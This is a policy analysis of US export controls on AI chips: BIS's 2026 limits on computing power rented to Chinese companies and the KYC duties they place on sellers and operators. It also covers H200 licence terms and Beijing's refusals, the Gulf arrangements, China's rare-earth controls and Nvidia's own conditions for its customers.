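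A contract to train one model for one client is fairly easy to classify, but "providing" models to a Chinese company could cover much more. Suppose the Singapore start-up trains a general chatbot on 800 H100s, and one of its thousand business customers is a retailer in Shenzhen. All 800 chips might count, or only those used to answer the retailer's questions, or none unless the start-up hands over the model itself. BIS would have a strong case for covering a start-up that exists to serve a single Chinese client, but a much weaker one for treating a single foreign subscription as rental of the whole cluster.

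The operator can't answer these questions from its billing data, so it has to ask the start-up to declare its clients and report any changes. In effect, the rule makes operators write a flow-down clause into their tenants' contracts, even where it doesn't prescribe one.

The rule excludes commercial recommender systems, such as software that picks the next video in an app or suggests products in an online shop. A Chinese retailer can rent more than 12,000,000 TPP for such a system without triggering the licence requirement, provided the exporter files a report with BIS. The system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used to rank, filter, or suggest" items to users, and it can't generate new content. If the retailer used the same chips at night to train a chatbot, the exclusion would no longer apply. An operator would have trouble detecting this without access to the retailer's code,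 but a switch from steady daytime use to long training runs would be a good reason to ask questions.

### What the seller must ask, and what a refusal means

Note 3 to section 744.24(a)(1) makes it much harder for a server maker that never asked about an operator's tenants to claim in its defence that it knew nothing about them.

The seller must obtain information about the operator's know-your-customer (KYC) checks and be able to give it to BIS. These checks must cover whether people or companies from a restricted country directly or indirectly own or control any of the operator's tenants. The seller doesn't have to investigate each tenant itself and can rely on the operator's work if the information is sufficient.

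If the operator can't or won't provide enough information, BIS treats this as a red flag and presumes that the seller has "knowledge" of the restricted use. The seller must resolve the red flag before shipping. For example, if the Osaka operator tells a server maker that its tenant list is confidential, the server maker must get the information some other way, apply for a licence or give up the sale.

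The presumption gives the seller a reason to ask and the operator a reason to answer, which the European ban on resale to Russia largely failed to do. But privacy law or a contract may prevent an honest operator from disclosing who owns its tenants. The auditor in the Jakarta clause would tell the server maker only whether the operator complied. Such a certificate might count as "sufficient information" under Note 3, since the note concerns the operator's checks and does not plainly require a list of names, but a server maker would be taking a risk by relying on one before BIS confirms that reading.

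The ownership test is also vague. A licence depends on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, but the KYC checks also cover "control". BIS included indirect ownership to stop companies from avoiding the rule through "corporate restructurings or spinoffs". For instance, a Hangzhou company could move its headquarters to Singapore while its Chinese founder kept most of the votes. Holland & Knight thinks BIS may have widened the meaning of "ultimate parent" to include control as well as ownership.

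BIS set a clearer test in a September 2025 rule, which extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least 50 percent owned by listed companies and made a significant minority stake a red flag (described in BIS's *News and Updates*). In November 2025, BIS suspended that rule for a year as part of a trade truce with China. Under section 744.24, by contrast, an operator that discovers a 15 percent Chinese shareholder in a Singapore tenant has to decide for itself whether that shareholder has too much influence.

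The operator's duties continue after delivery, so the seller must tell it to follow BIS's KYC guidance and warn it that a later change to the restricted use needs a licence. If the Osaka operator has only Japanese tenants in December 2026 and takes on the Shanghai company in 2028, it needs a licence before providing more than 12,000,000 TPP, because the change of use counts as a new in-country transfer.

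The rule covers whoever possesses the hardware, so an operator has the same duty even if it bought its servers second-hand or played no part in importing them. The original seller's duty depends on what it knew at the time of each sale, so an honest server maker wouldn't become liable in 2028 for an operator's later decision. It would discover the Shanghai tenant when it asked about KYC for the next order, if the operator wanted one and told the truth.

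### Licences for five countries

The new limit depends on knowledge, so it does little against an operator that lies. BIS therefore added a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil that applies whoever the tenants are. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) reports that BIS considers the risk of diversion through these countries unacceptable. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. The United Arab Emirates has its own licence requirement, with an exception for approved entities.

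A Malaysian operator that serves only Malaysian hospitals now needs a licence for advanced chips. BIS will weigh the effect on American security and foreign policy, the strength of Malaysia's export controls and how well its government cooperates on enforcement. An operator can do little about the last two, however good its records are. Malaysia's permit requirement for AI chips should help its companies, if officials enforce it.

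Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States don't need this licence, provided that the supplier reports the shipments each month. As National Law Review (2026) sets out in a separate article on the rule, the report covers:

- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents;
- the final destination and any additional end users;
- the product's name, stock number and export classification;
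- its TPP, the quantity and the transaction date.

The supplier must file its report by the first business day of the following month. If it ships servers to an American cloud company's site in Singapore on 10 December 2026, the report is due on 4 January 2027. The reports give BIS a record of where the chips went and who was supposed to have them, which could make later inspections easier. They don't have to include chip-hours or what anyone computed, so they would be of little use for finding large training runs.

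The exclusion gives American cloud companies a commercial advantage over local rivals in these countries, because they can take delivery without waiting for a BIS decision. But section 744.24 still applies to them. An American operator in Singapore that rents 800 H100s to a Shanghai company needs a licence for that use, just as the Osaka operator does, even if it files its monthly reports.

### The deadline for existing tenants

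Operators already renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies must obtain a licence within 90 days of the rule taking effect, by 17 February 2027, to continue the service. As Morrison Foerster describes the wording, applying by that date is not enough. An operator that misses the deadline may "face future export restrictions".

That phrase suggests BIS's main threat is to stop the operator from getting more chips. This may be sensible for an operator abroad that BIS can't easily take to court. But WilmerHale points out that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition the 90-day licence would lift. If an operator imported its chips legally in 2024 and has rented them to the same tenant ever since, it is unclear what new export, reexport or transfer the operator would be making in February 2027.

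The provision also applies to "significant" computing power but doesn't define the term for this purpose. WilmerHale thinks BIS probably means the 12,000,000 limit. An operator below that limit would still want confirmation, because it could lose future supplies if that reading is wrong.

BIS's contested reading of the 2023 rule makes applying for a licence riskier, because it tests whether a Chinese company uses more than half of a data centre's computing power, however small the data centre. The table shows how this test and the new limit apply together when an operator rents H100s to one Chinese company.

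| H100s rented to the company | All H100s in the data centre | Company's share | Aggregate TPP rented | Above the new limit? | Main user under BIS's reading of the 2023 rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 1,000 | 60% | 9,499,200 | No | Yes |
| 600 | 10,000 | 6% | 9,499,200 | No | No |
| 800 | 10,000 | 8% | 12,665,600 | Yes | No |
| 800 | 1,000 | 80% | 12,665,600 | Yes | Yes |

A small operator could therefore stay below the new limit and still be, in BIS's view, in breach of a rule from 2023. BIS tells companies in that position to submit a voluntary self-disclosure, but an operator that does so may admit to a violation that a court would not have found. BIS may learn about the tenant anyway, either from a supplier or from the operator itself, which may have to describe the same conduct when it applies for a licence to continue the service.

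The words "for an entity" can reasonably cover a company that buys chips through someone else, and may even cover a data centre that an operator builds entirely for one Chinese tenant. The 50 percent test is harder to read into those words, and BIS set out that figure only in the preamble to the 2026 rule. BIS could more fairly expect operators to cooperate if it promised not to penalise those who came forward by the February deadline.

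### Foundries already had to check the designer

The same kind of duty applies at the other end of the hardware chain, to foundries that make chips for designers whose customers they may never deal with. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) created the presumption that advanced processors are controlled AI chips. A foundry that can't overcome that presumption has to treat an ordinary phone processor as an AI accelerator.

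In April 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) summarised three main ways to overcome the presumption. The foundry could work with a designer that BIS had approved, an "authorised" designer that met set criteria, or an approved packaging firm. A packaging firm can count the transistors in the finished product and attest that there are too few for an advanced accelerator. The usual limit is 30 billion, while an H100 has 80 billion. The attestation relies on a physical fact about the chip, so a designer can't defeat it just by lying about its customers.

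Under the November rule, a foundry can no longer rely on such attestations if the designer or its ultimate parent is in China, certain other countries under tighter export controls, or one of the five newly licensed countries. The designer itself generally needs approved or authorised status. National Law Review advises foundries to recheck each customer's location and parent company, since a designer in California with a parent in Singapore could now fall under the stricter rule.

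Foundries and packaging firms also need a licence to ship a controlled advanced chip anywhere in the world if its designer is neither approved nor authorised. Only designers with headquarters in Taiwan or certain partner countries can be authorised. Israel isn't one of those countries, so Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for Israeli designers that BIS has not already approved.

In both cases, missing information counts against the supplier. But the foundry has an easier job, because BIS lists the designers it has approved. A server maker has no equivalent list of operators, since BIS abolished its Validated End-User programme for data centres in the same rule. Each server maker must judge the operator's KYC checks for itself, so two of them could reach opposite conclusions about the same data centre.

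### What banks did when the checks became heavier

Banks have faced a similar problem for decades. A bank in New York may process dollar payments for a bank in Nairobi, whose customers it has never met. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, said in 2016 guidance that the New York bank must understand the Nairobi bank's business and controls, watch the payments and ask about any that look suspicious, but does not generally have to check the Nairobi bank's customers.

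FATF makes an exception when the Nairobi bank's customers can use the account in New York directly. The New York bank must then satisfy itself that the Nairobi bank has checked those customers and can supply information about them on request. Cloud rental is similar because the tenant uses the chips directly. But BIS goes further than FATF. It expects the seller to collect information about KYC checks before the sale, and it presumes the worst if the seller can't get enough.

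Many banks found it cheaper to drop customers than to check them. In 2013 the British bank Barclays moved to close the accounts of many money-transfer companies, including Dahabshiil, which many Somalis used to send money home. Dahabshiil won a temporary injunction in London and later settled with Barclays. In a World Bank survey published in 2015, three-quarters of large international banks reported a decline in the accounts they held for foreign banks. Falling profits and fear of penalties both contributed. FATF objected to banks dropping whole classes of customers without assessing each customer's risk, and warned that this could drive payments into less regulated channels.

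Chip sellers have less reason to behave this way towards a large operator, because a $150 million order can pay for a thorough investigation, whereas a bank may earn very little from a small money-transfer company. The danger is greater when the operator screens its own customers. A start-up that rents eight H100s and has a minority investor in Beijing brings in little revenue, yet the operator must still work out who controls it. The operator may prefer to turn the start-up away, even though exceeding the limit would take almost 95 times as many chips. Other operators would probably do the same, and the start-up might end up with one that checks its customers less carefully.

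The operator may also find it simpler to refuse every Chinese tenant, including those the rule allows. BIS might not mind. BIS (2026) says the rule should stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions, and bring the treatment of remote access closer to that of physical shipments. For those purposes, refusing a lawful Chinese tenant does less harm than accepting an unlawful one. Refusing lawful tenants hurts them and the operator, and eventually American chip companies if the customers they lose buy Chinese hardware instead.

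BIS's basic reasoning is sound. Eight hundred H100s in Osaka can train the same model for a Shanghai company as 800 in Shanghai, so controlling only the shipment leaves a gap. The presumption about refusals also makes sense, because otherwise sellers would profit from not asking. Some vagueness may help too, because if BIS set the ownership test at exactly 25 percent, Chinese investors could hold 24 percent to avoid it, much as bank customers split cash deposits to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold.

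That argument doesn't justify leaving the counting rules unclear. Without making evasion much easier, BIS could state whether operators must add up all their Chinese tenants, how to count a general model with one Chinese customer, and what kind of audit certificate a seller may rely on. It could also treat ownership above a fixed percentage as decisive and smaller stakes as a reason for further questions, as its 2025 rule for the Entity List did. Operators need these answers before the February deadline, which falls only 29 days after comments close.

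## Conditions in single licences and government agreements, and when buyers refuse

The November 2026 rule sets one limit for every data centre outside the United States. The US government can demand much more of the buyer when it licenses a particular sale, because it can refuse to grant the licence. The January 2026 rule on exporting Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China contains the fullest public set of such demands. The US government later approved sales of several hundred thousand H200s, but most of the chips never reached mainland China because the Chinese government would not let them in. Buyers in the Gulf accepted American terms and got access to better chips.

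### What the exporter certifies

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considers an application case by case only if the chip has a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is under both limits, with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of about 4,800 gigabytes a second. The exporter must also make nine certifications, which BIS added to the application requirements in the Export Administration Regulations.

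| What the exporter certifies | Where the evidence comes from | What the exporter can check |
|---|---|---|
| Chip specifications and number shipped for use in the US | Its own records | Nearly all of it |
| Exports will not delay US orders or divert foundry capacity from US customers | Order books and production plans | Most of it, though part is a forecast |
| China's share stays within the cap | Its own sales records | The sales, but not where American buyers installed the chips |
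| No military or weapons use, and no barred party, even by remote access | Government lists and the buyer's statements | Names, but not actual use |
| The buyer's KYC procedures | The buyer's description | That a description exists |
| Remote users in certain countries | The buyer's list | Whether the names appear on a restricted list |
| Limits on sharing models trained on the chips | The buyer's promise | Almost nothing |
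| Physical security | The buyer's description | The building, if the exporter visits |
| Laboratory test of each shipment | An independent laboratory | The laboratory's certificate |

The cap compares total computing power. The exporter adds up the TPP of every H200 shipped for use in the United States since the chip went on sale there, and the total for China and Macau may not exceed half of that. Suppose American customers had received 1,000,000 H200s:

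1,000,000 × 15,832 = 15.832 billion

50% of 15.832 billion = 7.916 billion

7.916 billion ÷ 15,832 = 500,000 H200s

Counting chips gives the same result as long as both countries get the same version. Past sales stay in the count, so a chip that a Texas data centre bought in 2024 still allows half a chip to go to China in 2026. The cap keeps China behind the United States in H200s but sets no fixed limit on how many it can have.

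The laboratory test guards against exporters shipping a more powerful chip than their licence describes, but it provides no information about the buyer. BIS can withdraw a laboratory's approval at any time and for any reason.

Testing the chips in the United States also helps the government collect money. President Trump had announced that the government would take 25 percent of the sales, but the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The government therefore charges a 25 percent tariff when the chips arrive from Taiwan, before they go on to China, as Mint explains. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that chips imported for American data centres are exempt.

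### Promises the exporter can only repeat

Besides the description of the buyer's KYC procedures, the exporter must send BIS a list of the remote users the buyer intends to serve who are in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in one of those places. A Chinese cloud company would have to list nearly all its users, and it constantly signs up new ones, so the list would soon be out of date. Users on the list may still use the chips unless they are military users or otherwise barred.

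A buyer that rents out the chips also may not transfer the weights of a model trained on them to any user not disclosed in the licence application, unless BIS agrees. It may not give a barred party remote access to such a model, even indirectly. The limit on sharing weights only controls who gets the model, although it resembles a safety term.

These limits are very broad. Alibaba has published the weights of many of its Qwen models for anyone to download. If it did the same with a model trained on licensed H200s, it would apparently break the limit on transfers, because BIS would not have approved the downloaders. To obey the limit on access, Alibaba would have to detect when an employee of a barred military laboratory opened an ordinary chatbot account.

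The exporter has to verify that a cloud company keeps to these limits, but the rule lets it do so "through the ultimate consignee, if necessary". Nvidia could therefore rely on Alibaba's own answers to check whether Alibaba was keeping its promise. Morgan Lewis warns that a buyer's certificate will not protect the exporter if other facts make it highly probable that the certificate is false, and suggests asking for new certificates periodically. A buyer whose certificate was false would then have to repeat the false statement, but the exporter still couldn't see who was logging in.

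BIS says it will routinely confirm the certifications by whatever methods it thinks appropriate, but its officials need the Chinese government's cooperation to inspect a site in China. According to Mint, sceptics said the security guarantees might be ineffective because they would come from companies such as Tencent, which have been linked to the Chinese military. Tencent denies being a military company. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official now at the Institute for Progress, argued that the US government would struggle to enforce the KYC terms on Chinese cloud companies.

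The administration's case for the sales didn't depend much on those terms. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. The administration argued that the chip was well behind Nvidia's best and wouldn't put China ahead in AI. Officials also seem to have hoped that sales would slow China's efforts to make its own chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*.

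Khan and the other critics are right that the terms depend too heavily on the buyer's word to keep the chips from military users, whom the rule bars. Weak customer checks do limited harm if the H200 is too old to matter much, but it can still train modern models.

### Licences without deliveries

In February 2026 the United States granted a licence for sales of "small amounts" of H200s to specific Chinese customers, according to an Nvidia filing cited in *Nvidia cracks Beijing’s nod for H200 chip sales* (Freifeld, Cherney and Mo, 2026). The following month Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had licences for many customers and was restarting production.

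By mid-May Washington had cleared about 10 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and JD.com, to buy up to 75,000 Nvidia H200 chips each. It had also approved Lenovo and Foxconn as distributors. Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026) reports that no chips had arrived because the buyers had pulled back after guidance from Beijing.

The first sizeable deliveries came in the summer, when ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s, according to Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. The two deliveries made up less than 5 percent of the 400,000 or more chips that those companies and Alibaba had won approval in January to buy. China's National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, approved each purchase separately and required most of the chips to stay outside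 the mainland.

By early November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, according to two unnamed people cited in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so these chips should already have passed every American pre-export check. If Nvidia kept to the cap, it must also have shipped at least 1.2 million H200s for use in the United States.

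On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the H200 and other licensed chips of that generation to China. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, gave no reason. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) puts Nvidia's sales of these products to Chinese customers at $2.4 billion for the quarter ending 25 October. At roughly $300,000 for an eight-chip server, that would pay for about 64,000 chips. Nvidia may have sold others earlier, but the difference between this and the figure of 600,000 suggests that buyers hadn't yet paid for much of the Hong Kong stock, or that the 600,000 figure is too high.

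### Beijing's own conditions

China had already turned away a weaker American chip. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with American export rules. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for location tracking in exported chips and asked Nvidia to explain the risks. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

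Beijing then told Chinese companies to stop buying the H20. Nvidia had promised its Chinese customers about 700,000 H20s, and thousands of unfinished chips were left at a packaging company, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban*. China also barred foreign accelerators from state-funded data centres.

The American terms for the H200 made this suspicion worse. The chips had to pass through the United States for a test meant to reassure the American government, and this reportedly made Chinese officials worry that they might contain hidden vulnerabilities, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*.

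Beijing also considered its own conditions. In December 2025 officials discussed making companies buy Chinese chips in a set ratio to H200s, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). By July 2026 officials were reportedly telling companies that they could have a limited number of H200s for training models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, but should favour Chinese processors for running models. Chinese buyers faced limits on quantity and use from both governments.

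It is hard to tell how much the American conditions contributed to the refusal. In March, The Indian Express' *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports* reported that American security requirements were delaying shipments and might persuade China not to buy. One person told Reuters in May that unspecified changes on the American side had partly caused Beijing's shift. The publicly known objections mostly concern tampering and dependence on American technology, so easing the KYC terms alone probably wouldn't have ended the refusal.

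### What the Gulf states accepted

In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved exports of up to 35,000 GB300s, or equivalent chips, to each of two companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Humain in Saudi Arabia. It made the approvals conditional on strict security and reporting requirements but didn't publish the detailed terms. Saudi Arabia's government also had to give assurances to the US government, according to The Indian Express.

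More is public about the UAE. The US and UAE governments agreed in May 2025 to cooperate on AI, with plans for a 5-gigawatt group of data centres in Abu Dhabi, starting with a 1-gigawatt site. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) reports that some UAE companies built special compliance programmes to meet the physical security, cybersecurity and anti-diversion terms of earlier licences. The firm expects the US government to want similar programmes from other companies in the region.

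In July 2026 BIS replaced individual licences for some UAE buyers with a list of approved recipients, which it set out in Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). A shipment of advanced chips needs no licence if the ultimate consignee and every end user are on the list. The list covers:

- UAE government agencies, but not state-owned companies or government contractors;
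- G42 and its cloud company Core42, until 6 April 2027;
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

G42 and Core42 will have to apply again to keep their status unless they become American companies by the April deadline. The rule doesn't specify what becoming an American company involves. An expiry date lets BIS review how a buyer has behaved before the next large delivery. Under the published rule, however, the two companies can avoid that review by becoming American, and a company's nationality is little evidence of its security.

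The November 2026 rule kept an exception for approved UAE recipients, but the exception does not cover the new limit on computing power for Chinese companies. That limit is in part 744 of the EAR, and under the July rule, approval does not override the end-use controls in that part. G42 would therefore need a licence to rent 800 H100s to a company in Shanghai, just as the Osaka operator would.

The American licences also reportedly required the UAE and Saudi Arabia to invest a dollar in the United States for each dollar they spent on AI infrastructure at home (Tom's Hardware, *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*). This condition is unrelated to diversion or safety, and the published terms do not require anyone in the Gulf to test models or report large training runs.

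### The March 2026 draft

In late February 2026 the Commerce Department sent other agencies a draft rule that would have extended parts of the Gulf arrangement to the rest of the world. The Indian Express carried Reuters' account of a document that set terms by the size of the installation:

- below 1,000 chips, a possible exemption if the exporter monitored the chips and the buyer used software that stopped them from being linked into a larger cluster;
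- up to 100,000 chips, assurances from the buyer's government;
- up to 200,000 chips, possible visits by American export-control officials as well;
- 200,000 chips or more, investment in American AI data centres or security guarantees.

Tom's Hardware's *New Commerce Department AI export rules could be seismic change for CSPs* instead describes possible inspections for the largest orders, so the exact terms may not have been settled yet. The software condition for small installations is the most interesting for safety. Training a large model takes many linked chips, so the condition would have limited what a buyer could train, and no one would have had to monitor the buyer's work.

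The Commerce Department withdrew the draft on 13 March, about two weeks after submitting it. Eastland (2026), in *US withdraws draft rule that called for permits*, reports that the official notice gave no explanation. A former official quoted in CNA's *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports* attributed the withdrawal to differing views within the administration. In July Kessler told Congress that the administration no longer planned to replace the AI Diffusion Rule.

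Khan thought the draft could help stop diversion and make very large clusters more secure. But he worried that a licence requirement covering the whole world was meant for bargaining with allies. The investment term supports his worry, because a French cloud company with an excellent security record would have had to invest just as much as a company that BIS distrusted. Requiring investment also makes the deal less attractive, so the buyer has less reason to accept inspections.

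### Substitutes and future supply

A buyer will accept a condition if buying the chip and complying is better for it than the best alternative. Once the chip is in its data centre, the buyer's main commercial reason to keep its promises is that it wants more chips later.

Chinese companies want the H200. In late October 2026 an eight-chip H200 server was on offer in mainland China for more than 6 million yuan ($900,000), about three times its price a year earlier, according to CNA. Chinese processors had yet to match the H200's capabilities and were in short supply. In a leaked transcript that DeepSeek hasn't confirmed is genuine, the AI company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, tells investors that he wanted 200,000 Huawei accelerators and was allocated 16,000. The H200 prices are better evidence, and they suggest that many Chinese companies would put up with American conditions if the choice were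 theirs.

The Chinese government decides whether to accept American chips, and it also cares about what China will be able to make in five years. Every H200 that a Chinese company buys may be a lost sale for Huawei. The administration hoped to keep China dependent on American chips, which is a good reason for the Chinese government to refuse them, even if that badly hurts Chinese companies in the meantime.

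The buyers also found an American substitute. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. These cards are weaker than the H200 but comply with American export rules. The buyers can therefore presumably get them without handing over lists of their tenants, which makes such conditions on the H200 much less effective.

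The United States has also given Chinese buyers little reason to count on future supply. It has tightened controls several times since 2022, halted H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again a few months later. A Chinese company could keep every promise and still lose its supply when US policy next changes. A cautious company would therefore buy as many chips as it could now and worry less about its reputation with BIS.

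Gulf buyers had fewer alternatives. Huawei couldn't meet demand in China, so it was unlikely to equip several gigawatts of data centres in Abu Dhabi. G42's chief executive told the *Financial Times* in December 2023 that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware to keep its American partners. The planned cluster will need deliveries for years, so a breach at the first 1-gigawatt site would put deliveries for the other four gigawatts at risk.

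A seller can hold to its terms more easily when it doesn't need the sale. China once provided 13 percent of Nvidia's revenue, but the $2.4 billion of licensed sales made up only about 2 percent of its revenue in the latest quarter. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November 2026 rule could cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion in data-centre revenue the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Kress replied that the rule would not reduce total revenue because many other customers were waiting. Nvidia can do without a buyer that refuses its terms as long as that queue lasts.

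### When the United States is the buyer

China has used the same kind of leverage with rare earths, metals used in powerful magnets for cars, missiles and factory machines. It refines most of the world's supply. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven of these metals and for magnets containing them. Under China's export-control law, the foreign user must promise not to change the stated use or pass the goods to anyone else without the Chinese government's permission. In June 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that officials were asking foreign companies for production details and customer lists, in effect a check on the customer's customers.

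In October 2025 China announced that certain foreign-made goods would need a Chinese licence if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of their value. The usual American threshold is 25 percent. China also said it would generally refuse licences for foreign military users. It suspended the October rules for a year under a trade truce but kept the licence requirement it had introduced in April. Presidents Trump and Xi extended the truce in September 2026.

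Western companies had little choice but to answer Beijing's questions, because a car maker can't redesign its motors in a month. Ford closed a Chicago plant for a week in May 2025 because it lacked magnets. Even after the truce, Chinese exports of rare earths to the United States were still about 75 percent below their pre-control level, according to a CSIS estimate in CNN's *トランプ氏と習氏、AI分野での協力誇示 それでも突きつけられる厳しい現実*. China had separately banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that China's suspension of that ban was due to end in late November 2026, days after Beijing threatened to retaliate for the new chip rule.

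The American government responded by paying for a domestic substitute, much as Beijing had in response to the H200. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy a stake in MP Materials, which runs a rare-earth mine in California, and guaranteed it a minimum price of $110 a kilogram for its main product. New refineries and magnet factories take years to build, so American manufacturers will probably have to keep disclosing their customers to Beijing for some time.

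## Conditions that Nvidia sets for its own customers

During 2026 Nvidia also began to choose its customers more strictly, and some of what it asked of them went beyond what American law requires. Its new conditions are all diversion terms.

### From the approved-buyer list to the Senate hearing

In mid-July the *Financial Times*, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, reported that Nvidia had more than halved the number of customers in Asia that could buy its AI chips (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia builds a white list*). Nvidia had drawn up a list of approved buyers and tightened its vetting in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan, reportedly by visiting sites, checking contracts and interviewing end users. Companies that failed the vetting could reapply if they made changes.

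On 3 November the same newspaper reported that Nvidia was telling cloud companies to sell at least 51 percent of their services to non-Chinese customers. Libertad Digital's *Nvidia limita el acceso de China a sus chips* (2026) attributes this to five people, who said that Nvidia's sales and regional teams had passed on the requirement orally. It applied worldwide, but only to new contracts. Two people said Nvidia had introduced it over the summer to pre-empt criticism in Washington. The Standard's *Nvidia orders data centre clients to reduce China exposure, FT reports* states that Reuters could not immediately verify the report. Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia orders partners to cut China exposure* states that Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied it to the news agency AFP.

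Nvidia itself set the next condition on 30 November, when it announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence, its software for confirming which chips a customer has and where they are. The stated purpose, quoted in Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*, is to let customers "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits". Nvidia also said it would keep visiting customers' sites after delivery to check that the chips were still there.

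Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, defended these steps before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. He cited the tracking software but said that "no company alone can stop smuggling", according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that he also confirmed that Nvidia has a "no-sell" list of companies it refuses to supply. The evidence for a list of approved buyers still comes only from the newspaper's three sources.

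### What the buyer promises and what happens if it fails

| Condition | What the buyer must do | Who checks | Consequence of failing | Does it bind the next party? | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved-buyer list | Pass Nvidia's vetting | Nvidia | No sales until it makes changes and reapplies | No, though Nvidia may question end users | Three unnamed people |
| 51 percent requirement | Sell most of its services to non-Chinese customers | Nvidia's sales and regional teams | None announced; presumably fewer chips or none | No, but it limits which tenants the operator can accept | Five unnamed people |
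| Fleet Intelligence | Run the software and show where its chips are | BIS, using information from the software | None announced | No | Nvidia's announcement |
| Site checks | Let Nvidia see the chips after delivery | Nvidia | Nvidia has cut off one customer | No | Nvidia's announcement and Huang's testimony |

Nvidia hasn't disclosed how it would enforce the new requirements or penalize neoclouds that ignore them, according to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership*. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia also gave no start date for Fleet Intelligence and did not explain how it would check locations during an audit. Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips so far, about a sixth of the number of H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong in early November.

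The one known penalty is loss of supply. Huang told senators that Nvidia stopped selling to the Singapore company Megaspeed in June 2025 after Megaspeed seemed unwilling to let Nvidia's staff inspect some boxed equipment, according to IANS's summary of his testimony, *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks*. But Malaysian trade records show that Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing, imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 processors in November 2025, according to Bloomberg figures cited in Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026). If the records are right, a company that Nvidia refuses to supply could still get Nvidia's newest chips from someone else.

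The privity problem applies here too, because a neocloud that buys from a server maker may have promised Nvidia nothing. Huang said that Nvidia requires its direct customers to obey export controls but sees very little of what happens further down the chain, according to Business Today's *How Nvidia's AI chips are reaching China despite US export curbs*. To bind such a buyer to the Fleet Intelligence requirement, Nvidia would have to get the server maker to pass it on, or write it into the software licence that each user accepts.

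Nvidia has influence over server makers because they need its chips. After the BIS rule of 19 November, it reportedly told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*, an article on the Malaysian site Lowyat.NET. Nvidia could similarly instruct server makers to check the no-sell list before every sale.

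### Fifty-one percent of what?

News reports differ on what the 51 percent measures. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers* describes it as a share of the services a cloud company sells. TechRadar's *Nvidia reportedly tells data center customers to trim exposure* calls it a share of revenue in one passage and of services in another.

The difference can decide whether an operator complies. Suppose the operator in Jakarta rents 2,200 of its 4,000 H100s to a Chinese company at a bulk price of $2 an hour, and the other 1,800 to smaller non-Chinese customers at $3:

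Non-Chinese share of chips: 1,800 ÷ 4,000 = 45%

Non-Chinese share of revenue: $5,400 ÷ ($5,400 + $4,400) = 55%

The operator meets the requirement if Nvidia counts revenue but not if it counts chips. Such a case could easily arise because large tenants often get discounts.

Other parts of the requirement are just as unclear. A company might count as Chinese because of its headquarters, its parent or its shareholders. If all revenue counts, a telephone company could fill a small cloud division with Chinese tenants and still comply because of its phone revenue. An exemption for existing contracts might or might not apply after they are renewed. An auditor can't certify compliance without knowing how to interpret these terms, and two Nvidia sales managers might interpret them differently.

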